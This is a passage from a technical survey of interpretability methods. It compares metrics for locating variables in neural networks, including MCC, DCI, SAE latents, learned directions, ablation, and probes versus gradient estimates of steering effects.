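A null encoder produces random numbers unrelated to the factors, so it should score near zero on a good metric. An untrained network is a different baseline, because its units still depend on the input. The null encoder scored 0.83 on MCC when there were as many factors as units and twice as many examples as units.

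With few examples, some noise units correlate with a factor by accident, and the matching step seeks out these accidents. Over n examples, the correlation between a noise unit and a factor varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of m such correlations is roughly

√(2 log m / n),

where log is the natural logarithm. If there are many more units than factors, nearly every factor can be matched to a unit with a correlation of about this size, so the average is about this size too.

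Joshi and colleagues conclude that the ratio of units to examples governs the error, and they consider MCC unreliable when the ratio exceeds 0.1. Their formula doesn't fully support this rule, because it can give different values for the same ratio. At a ratio of one half, it gives 0.48 for 10 units and 20 examples, which is the figure they quote, but 0.05 for 4,096 units and 8,192 examples.

The formula also doesn't explain a score as high as 0.83. The team attributes the gap to small samples, but 0.83 looks too high even for 20 examples. With that many examples and 10 noise units, the largest correlation with a given factor is typically about 0.42. The general warning still holds, since even 0.4 is far from zero.

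Measuring the floor is safer than calculating it. Joshi and colleagues recommend running every metric on a null encoder with the same numbers of units, factors and examples, and reporting the result next to the real score. In their tests, R² stayed near zero for noise because it measures predictions on examples that the probe has not seen, while D rose moderately when examples were scarce.

Overall, R² was the most robust of the three, since neither correlated factors nor noise distorted it. But it gives the same score to separate copies of the factors and linear mixtures of them, which is the main distinction that assigning units requires.

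### How the importance measure changes D

D depends on how the researcher measures importance. The original DCI, from 2018, used the Lasso or a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree predicts a factor by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the units, and a unit's importance is how much the tests on it improve the prediction. The widely used implementation described in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* instead uses gradient-boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

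The two-unit network shows how much the choice can matter. The table assumes independent factors and standardised units, and doesn't normalise the columns.

| Importance measure | u₁ (for x₁, x₂) | u₂ (for x₁, x₂) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Single-unit R² | 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Least-squares coefficient | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 0.41 |
| Lasso coefficient, λ = 0.1 | 0.90, 0.66 | 0, 1.07 | 0.42 |
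| Lasso coefficient, λ = 0.3 | 0.70, 0 | 0, 0.41 | 1 |

At λ = 0.3, the penalty is just strong enough for the Lasso to drop u₁ from the prediction of x₂. Each factor then depends on a single unit, so D and C are both perfect, although u₂ is still a mixture. The problem shows only in informativeness, with an average R² of 0.66 across the two predictions. The theorem of Eastwood and colleagues applies only when prediction, D and C are all perfect.

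Vafaii's dissertation, *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function with Generative Modeling* (2023), studies autoencoders trained on synthetic patterns of visual motion, with factors that describe the movement of the observer and of objects. Vafaii first took importances from the Lasso but found that the DCI scores depended strongly on the penalty. The final version uses ordinary linear regression with permutation importance, the accuracy lost by shuffling a unit's values across examples.

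Permutation importance removes the penalty from the calculation, but it still assigns importance to suppressors. In a linear regression, shuffling a standardised unit with coefficient β raises the mean squared error by 2β². In the two-unit network, the importances for predicting x₁ and x₂ are therefore 2 and 2 for u₁, and 0 and 4 for u₂, which gives a D of 0.50. The unit that lowers the score is still u₁, even though it copies x₁ exactly.

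### Duplicates and noise under the Lasso

Carbonneau and colleagues compared Lasso and random-forest importances on constructed codes. In one test, two units copied each of four factors, and in another, four units copied each of two factors. Completeness should drop in both tests, because more than one unit encodes each factor. If the copies share the importance equally, the formula gives a completeness of 0.67 in the first test and 0.33 in the second.

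| Code | C, Lasso | C, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of each factor | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Four copies of each factor | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Sine and cosine of each factor | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The Lasso keeps one copy of each factor and drops the others, as it did with units a and b earlier, so the code looks perfectly compact.

The Lasso also produced scores that were too high for noise. With eight factors and eight units of pure noise, D and C were above 0.3, even with 20,000 examples. The regression predicted almost nothing, but the penalty set some coefficients to zero and left a few tiny ones. D and C depend only on the coefficients' relative sizes, so these accidental coefficients raised the scores as if a few units were specialised.

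Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with a random forest as the best all-round metric. It handles nonlinear relationships and duplicate units, and it scored noise near zero. It was also by far the slowest metric they tested, and it needs a fair amount of data and careful tuning. An overfitted forest makes the disentanglement (D) and completeness (C) scores too low.

### Tree importances in wide networks

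That recommendation was based on codes with at most a few units per factor. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) found that tree importances mislead when a network has hundreds of units. The study used gradient-boosted trees, which concentrate importance on a few units even when many carry the information.

On images of simple shapes, a network with 1,000 units and random weights got a higher D than a trained autoencoder with 10 units. The study proposes replacing the trees with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's value reduces uncertainty about a factor. It then applies the same entropy formula, and the order reverses:

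| | D with tree importances | D with mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, 1,000 units | 0.198 | 0.038 |
| Trained autoencoder, 10 units | 0.123 | 0.147 |

The same happened with BYOL, a method that trains a network to represent altered versions of the same picture similarly. For a BYOL network with 1,000 units, tested on photographs of toys, D was 0.51 when computed with trees and 0.08 with mutual information. A 10-unit autoencoder scored 0.33 and 0.24.

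An invented example in the study explains the effect. Two units copy two factors, and all the others equal the average of both. Suppose the importance measure credits only two units for each factor, the copy and one randomly chosen average. If both factors happen to use the same average, that unit looks mixed. If they use different ones, every credited unit appears to serve a single factor and D is 1. With m units, the chance of picking the same one is 1/(m − 2), so by the definitions above the expected D is

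1 − 1/(3(m − 2)).

This is 0.67 with three units and more than 0.999 with 1,000, although 998 of the 1,000 units are mixtures. The paper gives a lower figure for three units, apparently because of errors in the weighting and the base of the logarithm. The example assumes sparse importances rather than deriving them from how trees work, but the measured importances for BYOL were much sparser than the mutual information.

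Like other single-unit scores, mutual information counts duplicates and gives suppressors a score of zero, but it also gives a unit that copies one factor a positive score for any factor correlated with that one.

A layer of 1,000 units can also have a low average score but contain a few specialised units. When the study kept only the two most specialised units for each factor of the simple shapes, BYOL's mutual information score rose from 0.31 to 0.54. Some increase is expected because the study selected and graded the units by the same measure, but the result suggests that some factors had dedicated units in a mostly mixed layer.

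### DCI-ES

Eastwood and colleagues extended DCI with two more scores, explicitness (E) and size (S). They first compare three representations: a noisy copy of the factors, the raw image, and a linear mixture of the factors. A linear probe does well on the noisy copy, but no probe can remove the noise. A linear probe does badly on the raw image, but a powerful enough probe predicts the factors better from the image than from the noisy copy. A linear probe recovers the factors perfectly from the linear mixture, even though D can be zero. D, C and I don't show how powerful a probe has to be to recover the factors.

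To measure explicitness, the researcher trains a series of probes of increasing capacity, such as deeper and deeper decision trees, and plots the prediction error of each. Let A be the area between this curve and the lowest error the representation allows. Then

E = 1 − A / [½ (κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)],

where κ_min and κ_max are the smallest and largest capacities, ℓ_base is the error of a simple guess such as the factor's average, and ℓ_best is the lowest error possible, usually zero. E is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any other. It is 0 if the error falls in a straight line from ℓ_base to ℓ_best as capacity grows.

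Explicitness (E) has to be read together with informativeness (I). Pure noise would get an E of 1, because no probe improves on the simplest one. But if E and I are both 1 and the simplest probe is linear, the units are an invertible linear transformation of the factors. Disentanglement (D) and completeness (C) then show whether each unit is a copy of one factor or a mixture of several, which R² can't show.

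Size is the number of factors divided by the number of units. Eastwood and colleagues computed the scores for autoencoders of different widths, trained on photographs of a robot arm with seven known factors:

| Units | I | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

Beyond ten units, widening the layer added almost no information, but explicitness kept rising. The team attributes this to the linear probe having more coefficients in a wider layer. Reporting size shows the trade-off between size and explicitness, as well as the duplicates that the Lasso hides.

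D and C can also be computed for probes with no built-in measure of importance, such as neural networks. The team used SAGE, which measures each unit's average contribution to the probe's accuracy across different combinations of the other units. This average can be zero even for a unit the probe uses, if the unit helps on some examples and hurts on others. The theorem for nonlinear probes then no longer applies, so perfect scores from SAGE don't prove that each factor has its own unit. Eastwood and colleagues suggest averaging the absolute value of each contribution instead, so that positive and negative effects can't cancel.

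## What if no single unit holds the variable?

Asking which unit holds a variable assumes that a single unit does. In some networks, several units encode the variable jointly, or the units that encode it also encode other variables. In others, many units carry the variable, and removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Researchers therefore also look for directions, which are weighted sums of units, and for subspaces, which are sets of directions. They disagree about whether these are better places to look than single units.

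### A variable that needs two units

Joshi and colleagues' example of a distributed code was a variable

v = √(a₁² + a₂²),

where a₁ and a₂ are units. The two units together determine v exactly. But if we know only that a₁ = 1, then v could be 1 or any larger number.

Suppose the units are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. A linear probe on either unit gets an R² of zero, because flipping the unit's sign doesn't change v. A nonlinear probe does better. The best prediction of v² from a₁ is a₁² + 1, which explains half the variance of v², and a₂ explains the other half. The derivative of v with respect to a₁ is a₁/v, which has a signed mean of zero and a mean absolute value of 2/π, or about 0.64. The same holds for a₂, so the two units tie on every score, and assigning v to either one would be arbitrary.

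Many distributed codes are easier to deal with. If v = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂, the single-unit R² values are 0.36 and 0.64, but the direction (0.6, 0.8) carries v exactly. We can rotate the axes so that one new coordinate equals v, and then assign v to that coordinate. With the square root, rotation doesn't help. The sum a₁² + a₂² is a squared length, and rotation preserves lengths, so v depends in the same way on any two perpendicular axes in the plane. We can assign v to the plane, but not to a direction in it. (Metrics that match each factor to one unit, such as the MCC, underrate such codes, as the sine and cosine example showed.)

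### More features than units

A representation can be distributed, and it can also be in superposition, meaning that it holds more features than it has units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) point out in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that neither property determines whether we can disrupt one computation while sparing another.

A layer of two units can hold three features if each has its own direction, 120° from the others:

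| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the units have the values (1, 0). Reading the layer along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero leaves the right answer. If all three features are active, they cancel, and the layer looks the same as when none are active. The scheme therefore works only if the features are rarely active together. Unit 1 responds to all three features, so it can't be assigned to just one of them.

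SAEs are meant to undo superposition, but they can fail through feature splitting, in which several latents share one concept. They can also fail through absorption, in which a latent for a general concept does not activate on some examples because a more specific latent represents that concept instead.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how much SAEs split a concept across latents. They generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then trained several kinds of SAE on activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most latents tracked one concept (high disentanglement), but each concept was spread over many latents (low completeness). Probe accuracy generally kept rising until the probe used about ten latents.

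*A is for Absorption* (Chanin and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example of absorption. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a latent seemed to detect words that begin with S, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead and supplied the first-letter information. Training penalises active latents, so using one latent for "short" incurs a smaller penalty than using two. A researcher who assigns "begins with S" to the general latent will be right about most words but wrong about exceptions that are hard to predict.

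### Steering one latent moves several concepts

High disentanglement suggests that a researcher could change one concept without affecting the others. To test this, Mueller and colleagues picked the latent that correlated best with each concept value, such as past tense, and set it to five times its highest natural activation. They used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the evidence for every concept changed.

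Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended value by the summed effects on all values of the other concepts. With nearly uncorrelated training concepts, the score in Pythia-70M averaged 0.29 for a standard SAE and 0.84 for one that keeps a fixed number of latents active. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages were 0.25 and 0.45. A score of 0.29 means the unintended effects add up to more than three times the intended one. These effects are spread over seven to nine values, so each averages a little under half the intended effect.

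Although each latent affects several concepts, two latents can act independently. The effect of steering two together was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98.

Real text never activates a latent at five times its maximum, so some of the spillover to other concepts may come from the strength of the intervention. Even so, a score matrix with one large entry per row did not predict which concepts would change.

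### Single units against learned subspaces

Saha and colleagues asked whether a network that looks disorganised unit by unit might be well organised along other axes. They trained recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, with 256 units on 11 tasks from neuroscience. For one pair of tasks, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus or report which of two stimuli was stronger. The team looked for two sets of coordinates, one for each task, in three ways:

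- unit level, where each set consists of actual units
- rotation, where the sets may be any perpendicular directions
- linear, where the directions need not be perpendicular

They then set one set of coordinates to zero at every time step and measured accuracy on both tasks. Their index is

DDI = (smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy) − (larger of the two unintended drops),

or zero if the difference is negative. It is high only if removing each set damages its own task and spares the other.

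| Activation function | Units | Rotation | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

In the tanh networks, 30% of the units varied much more during one task than during the other, but ablating these specialised units impaired performance on both tasks. A search for a better division of the units raised the index only to 0.08. In the softplus networks, 74% of the units were specialised, and the team could separate the tasks without changing axes.

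In another task, the network received noisy motion and colour signals and had to report one of them. Linear subspaces of 15 dimensions separated the two, but neither units nor rotations did at any size the team tried. Removing the motion subspace cut accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, close to guessing, and accuracy on colour only to 84%. Removing the colour subspace cut accuracy on colour to 56% and on motion to 85%. Removing everything outside the two subspaces cut both to 72%, so the separation was incomplete.

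Flexible axes have some built-in advantage, since every division of the units is also a rotation and every rotation is also a linear map. To check whether flexibility alone could explain the result, the team tried random linear maps that stretched the activations as much as the learned maps did. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009 on the motion and colour task, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps. Maps trained on shuffled targets reached 0.01. On pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, where the method should fail, the index never exceeded 0.06. The learned subspaces therefore reflect something in the networks, not just the flexibility of the maps.

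The team found a similar pattern in image and language models, though there they measured how well each subspace retrieves similar items instead of ablating anything. In the image model Swin-Base, pictures close together in the style subspace shared a style 16 times as often as pictures close together in the content subspace. When the subspaces had to be made up of individual units, the ratio was 1.1.

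### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting language models, compared neurons, SAE latents and learned directions on the same variables. The test runs the model on two inputs, copies part of the activations from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes as it should. For example, suppose the first input is 17 + 25, which requires carrying a one, and the second is 30 + 47, which does not. If the copied part holds the carried digit and nothing else, the model should answer 32 instead of 42 for the first input.

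For neurons, principal components and SAE latents, the team trained a mask that chooses which coordinates to copy. For learned directions, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the directions themselves to produce the right answers. They copied the whole vector as a baseline. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

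| Variable and model | Learned directions | Neurons | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option, simple questions (Gemma-2) | 79 (96) | 56 (76) | 55 (74) | 48 (57) | 43 (69) |
| Position of the correct option, science questions (Gemma-2) | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Letter of the answer, science questions (Gemma-2) | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
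| Continent of a city (Gemma-2) | 75 (84) | 63 (65) | 63 (65) | 64 (70) | 48 (64) |
| Carried digit (Llama-3.1) | 52 (66) | 52 (64) | 47 (61) | 41 (60) | 35 (46) |

On MIB, learned directions usually scored highest, and SAE latents were usually no better than neurons. But on the synthetic sentences, SAE latents matched single concepts much better than neurons did. These results are compatible because the sentence study measured correlation, while MIB measures the effect of an intervention.

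A high score in MIB does not always mean that a method has located a variable precisely. For the letter of the answer, copying the whole vector at the best layer scored 100%, presumably because the answer is already determined at that layer and is copied along with everything else. The position of the correct option is a harder test, because the right response combines the position from one question with the letters from the other. Learned directions had their largest lead on that variable.

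The mask can select any number of neurons, so the "neurons" column shows how well a variable fits into some set of them. It doesn't describe single neurons either.

The mixture of test pairs also affects the scores. In the city task, half the questions ask about an attribute other than the one copied, so the answer should stay the same. An intervention that did nothing would score about 50%. For a city's country, neurons averaged 50% in Gemma-2 and learned directions averaged 57%, which is weak evidence for either. *PLOT* (2026) criticises such mixtures for this reason and separately tests whether the answer changes when it should and stays the same when it should.

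*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) summarises a competition based on MIB, in which methods that use nonlinear maps did substantially better than the baselines. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, used linear subspaces but changed the training. The researcher lists the possible answers and gives a rule for how copying should change them, and the model's own probabilities supply the rest, so the researcher doesn't have to provide a correct answer for every pair of inputs. With equal data and training, the method performed about as well as DAS.

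Muratore and Mathis avoided nonlinear maps because success with a more powerful map is weaker evidence about the network. The choice is difficult for the square-root variable because no single direction can capture it, but a map flexible enough to do so might compute things that the network never does.

### When many units carry the same thing

Even a unit that clearly tracks a variable may be dispensable. Suppose later layers use the average of 100 units that all copy the variable. Zeroing one unit changes the average by only 1%, whereas removing their shared direction removes the variable.

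*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) reports something close to this in a language model with 125 million parameters. A quarter of each feed-forward block consisted of special units that compute "A and B" or "A and not B" from two signals between 0 and 1. Some were easy to interpret, including one in the first layer that separated frequent function words and punctuation from content words such as "Nintendo". Ablating that unit changed the model's prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats, or about 0.1% in perplexity. Removing the direction that separates function words from content words, which removes it from all units at once, raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction.

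The layer as a whole was important, since zeroing all its special units raised the loss by 2.23 nats. In deeper layers, removing the special units from one layer at a time raised the loss only slightly. But removing the special units from all layers at once raised it by 5.16 nats, while the increases from the separate removals add up to about 3.5. This would be expected if layers can partly compensate for each other.

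The factor of 148 comes from comparison with a weak baseline. The layer's output has 768 dimensions, and a random direction contains on average only 1/768 of its variance, so removing one should have little effect. A random direction with as much variance as the tested direction would be a stricter comparison. The result is still good evidence that ablating single units can understate the importance of what they represent.

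### Different sets of units with the same effect

Redundancy can also lead two researchers to different answers that both pass a causal test. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied Mamba-2, a language model that carries a compressed state forward through a text. Its units are heads, each with a gate that controls how strongly the current word changes the state. Many gates open unusually wide at boundaries, such as the start of the text or a new line.

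The team selected two sets of heads. Set A contained heads that responded specifically to the start of the text, and set B contained those with the highest activation there. In the larger model, only 13 of the 254 heads in set B were also in set A. The team ablated each set, then only the heads that were not in the other set. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, compared with ablating the same number of random heads.

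| Heads ablated | Smaller model, start of text | Smaller model, new lines | Larger model, start of text | Larger model, new lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of A | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| All of B | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Only in A | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Only in B | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

For new lines in the larger model, two sets with no head in common both had a clear effect. The first two rows alone might suggest that two nearly separate sets do the same job everywhere, but the last two rows fully support this only in that case. At the start of the text in the larger model, the heads found only in B mattered no more than random ones, so B's effect came largely from the 13 heads it shared with A. In the smaller model, the heads found only in A did less damage than random heads.

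The shared heads also mattered in every case but never accounted for the whole effect, because at least one of the two remaining sets of heads always had an effect of its own. Jiang and Zhang recommend checking other localisation claims the same way, by selecting units with a second method and then ablating the units on which the two methods disagree.

### The case for single units

Some networks do have specialised units. In the softplus networks, removing groups of actual units separated the two tasks nearly as well as removing learned subspaces. In Mamba-1, where each channel has its own gate, ablating the channels that respond to the start of the text raised the loss there by 2.13 to 3.76 nats more than ablating random channels. Jiang and Zhang suggest that Mamba-2 heads have to serve several purposes because all the channels in a head share one gate, though Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 also differ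 in other ways.

However, the specialised units are not the only ones whose removal can make the model fail at a task. In the larger Mamba-1 model, removing the start-of-text channels reduced success at finding a fact hidden in a long text from 30 out of 30 trials to none. Removing the most active of the other channels instead had the same effect.

There is also a theoretical argument for using neurons. An activation function such as softplus acts on each unit separately, so rotating the units before it would change what the network computes. The axes are therefore part of the architecture and don't have to be fitted. This argument is weaker for the vectors MIB tested, which came mostly from the residual stream, the running sum that a transformer's layers read from and add to. Later layers read this sum largely through linear maps, so we could rotate it and adjust the weights to compensate.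 MIB's results may therefore underrate neurons inside the feed-forward blocks. However, fixed axes don't guarantee specialised units. Tanh also acts on each unit separately, yet the tanh networks had no useful division into units.

A fixed basis still requires some fitting. A researcher has to choose among thousands of neurons, and MIB trained its masks on the same kind of intervention as its learned directions.

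### Can a learned direction do too much?

Copying a learned direction often changes a model's output more than copying the whole state, a problem that Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) noticed in *Whose Effect Is It?*. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state. In a test on film reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying one learned direction of the final state moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire review.

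To see how a part can exceed the whole, let Δ be the difference between the two runs' states and w the gradient of the output with respect to the state. For small changes, copying everything changes the output by w · Δ. Copying only a direction d of length one changes it by

(w · d)(d · Δ).

For any complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w · Δ, but some may be negative. If w and Δ are 60° apart, the direction halfway between them has 1.5 times the effect of the whole state, and the perpendicular direction in the same plane has −0.5 times. The network never applies one without the other, so the extra half comes from leaving out the negative effect. At an angle of about 78°, the best direction has three times the effect of the whole state.

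DAS is usually trained to make the desired answer as likely as possible, which rewards such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. With the usual objective, DAS also found effects at places in the network where copying the whole state had no significant effect. A researcher might take such a place for the location of the variable. (Earlier work had attributed one such case to a pathway that the network normally leaves dormant, but others dispute that reading.)

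This means that a learned direction needs to be compared with the whole state at the same place, just as a chosen set of units needs to be compared with other sets. Learned directions still have an advantage in MIB. To get the position of the correct option right, a method has to change the position while keeping the letters, and a strong push towards one answer isn't enough.

A direction can also predict the variable well but have too little effect on the network's performance. Saha and colleagues used linear regression to predict the strength of the motion signal from all 256 units and took the coefficients as an axis. They did the same for colour. The regressions had an R² of 0.77 for motion and 0.76 for colour, but removing either axis while the network ran changed its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They conclude that the network's computation depends on more than one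 dimension.

The team removed a filter rather than a pattern, which may also explain the result. In the earlier example with two brain channels, removing the direction of the filter (1, 2) turns the signal pattern (1, 0) into (0.8, −0.4), so most of the signal remains for another readout to use.

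## Does a high score mean that the network uses the unit?

The network had almost no need for the axis that predicted Saha and colleagues' motion signal so well. A single unit can also predict a variable well even though the network hardly needs it. Researchers first debated this for image classifiers, in which many units respond mainly to one class of picture. More recent studies look at SAE latents in language models, because people who want to change a model's answer need to know which latents to change.

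### The dispute over selective units

A unit in an image classifier is class-selective if it responds much more to one class than to the others. A common index is

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. The index is 1 if the unit responds to a single class and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. Like a probe score, it comes from watching the unit, not from changing it.

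*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) tests whether selective units matter more to the network by ablating units one at a time and measuring how much the loss rises. In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095, and ablating any one of many highly selective units caused almost no rise.

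Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much ablating it lowers overall accuracy, but found that selectivity predicts damage to particular classes. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Ablating that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Such losses are easy to miss in overall accuracy, because a 23-point drop in one class out of 365 lowers the average by just 0.06 points. In the network's last convolutional layer, more than half of the units lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when ablated, and the drop in the worst-affected class tended to be larger for more selective units.

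Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn a selective unit, because it removes the unit after the network has learned to work with it. They instead added the average selectivity index to the training objective, which let them raise or lower selectivity in all units together. One image classifier lost no accuracy when they cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5, and lost roughly two percentage points when they cut it by a factor of about 20. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than two points. Raising selectivity made every network perform worse. They also checked that the networks had not moved the selectivity from single units to weighted sums of units.

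So a network can classify well without selective units. But a localisation claim is about one network. Zhou and colleagues' network relied on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms, even if different training could have produced a network without such a unit.

### The effect of editing a latent

Guo and colleagues put the question in a precise form for SAE latents. Let H be a language model's activations on a prompt, and let F(H) be the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer. An intervention adds an edit Δ(H) to the activations. Steering adds a fixed amount of a latent's direction at the last word of the prompt. Ablation subtracts whatever the latent contributes at each word, so its edit varies from prompt to prompt. The effect of the intervention is the average of F(H + Δ(H)) − F(H), and its first-order estimate is

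α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)].

For an ablation, this is activation × gradient with the sign reversed. Software can compute it with one backward pass per prompt.

The target is therefore the effect of an edit on the model's own answer, and not whether the latent stores an input variable.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish", at a probability of 0.349. The team had ranked latents for this task with FDFI, an importance score that takes the dependence between latents into account. Ablating the top-ranked latent moved the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the latent in 23rd place raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter of the size. The gradient estimate came close to the actual change in both cases. (The team picked the example with a rule that required gradient selection to have done better than FDFI on the task, so it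 illustrates the difference but isn't evidence of how often it occurs.)

### Why observation alone cannot settle the effect

Suppose a model has two activations that are always equal, so that H = (X, X), and its output is F = x₂. A linear probe that predicts the output from the first activation has a slope of 1, which implies that adding 1 to that activation will raise the output by 1. The true effect is 0, because the output depends only on the second activation.

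As with the earlier input variables that always moved together, more data of the same kind can't correct the mistake. The output tx₁ + (1 − t)x₂ fits the observations equally well for any number t, but the effect of the edit is t.

Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if the average edit moves the activations along a direction in which the observed activations never vary, and the class of possible models is broad enough, then the observations place no limit on the effect. This applies to every score computed only from activations and outputs, including correlations, probe coefficients and penalized regressions. A gradient avoids the problem because it is computed from the model itself, which also determines the outputs for activations that never occurred.

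In the team's evaluation, well over 99% of the typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. This is largely because the team compared prompts in groups of at most eleven. Eleven points can differ in at most ten directions, while the activations at a single word have between 768 and 4,096 coordinates. Natural text as a whole certainly covers many more directions.

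### Three sources of disagreement

To compare a probe with the gradient on the same scale, Guo and colleagues multiply the probe's coefficient by the average change that the edit makes to the probe's input. Call this implied change ρ. Then

ρ − α = s + c − e.

Let ū be the average edit and γ the average gradient. Let v be the change in all the activations that, in the data, goes along with the same change in the probe's input. Finally, let b contain the least-squares slopes for predicting the output from all the activations. The three terms are

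- s = v · (b − γ), the Stein residual, which compares regression slopes with average gradients
- c = (v − ū) · γ, the omitted-variable term, which covers activations that usually move together with the probe's input but that the edit leaves alone
- e = E[(Δ(H) − ū) · (∇F(H) − γ)], the edit-gradient covariance, which is non-zero if the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together across prompts

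By Stein's identity, s is zero if the activations are normally distributed. It is also zero if the model is linear. The covariance e is zero for steering, because every prompt gets the same edit, but it can be large when we ablate a latent that rarely fires.

Each row of the next table isolates one term. The first three columns and the predictions follow examples in the paper, and the last column gives the actual average change from the whole edit.

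| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe predicts | Gradient predicts | Source of the gap | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | s = −2 | 4 |
| (X, X) | x₂ | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | c = 1 | 0 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to zero | −0.5 | −1 | e = −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the probe exactly matches the effect of the ablation, while the gradient overstates it by a factor of two. The decomposition explains the difference between a probe and a gradient, but the gradient only estimates the effect of a large edit.

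### How large is the gap in language models?

The team studied four models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), using one SAE at one layer of each. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving the last letter of a word and adding two numbers. The team used about four fifths of the 8,828 prompts to choose latents and nearly all the rest to evaluate them. They compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, because a probe fitted across groups mostly detects differences between answers and lengths.

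The latents in the table below come from FDFI. The second column gives the median size of the gradient effect as a share of the probe coefficient, for steering at the last word. The other columns cover ablations of single latents. They show how often each method correctly predicted whether the answer's log probability would rise or fall, and how well its predictions correlated with the actual changes.

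| Model | Gradient effect / probe coefficient | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

A noisy probe coefficient could make the ratio in the second column small even if the true coefficient and the gradient effect were equal. The team simulated this case 20,000 times for each model. The simulated ratios had medians of 7% to 23%, and no simulation gave a ratio as low as the real one. Much of the gap comes from correlated activations. The team roughly estimates that the rest of the activations predict about 99% of the variance in a typical latent's direction, so the data contain almost no cases in which that direction changes alone.

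The probe's success rates of 17% to 35% are below chance mainly because of how the team counted. The probe reads only the last word of the prompt. If a latent never fires there, the probe predicts that ablating it changes nothing, and the team counted every such prediction as a wrong sign. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted essentially no change for about a third of the latents, although the gradient estimate was not negligible. Probes that read an average over all the words avoided this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient estimate for 34% to 54% of latents on these three models and about 16% on Llama. They also still overstated the size of the effect. Some of the disagreement about sign will be noise. In a related comparison for steering, 141 latents had a probe coefficient and a gradient effect that were both clearly different from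 zero, and the signs were opposite for 27 of them.

How accurately the gradient predicts the effect of steering depends on the size of the step. The team first steered latents with large probe coefficients by a quarter of a standard deviation. The gradient was closer than the probe coefficient to the actual effect for all 380 latents, and the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. But these steps changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent, and any correct gradient will predict the effect of a small enough step.

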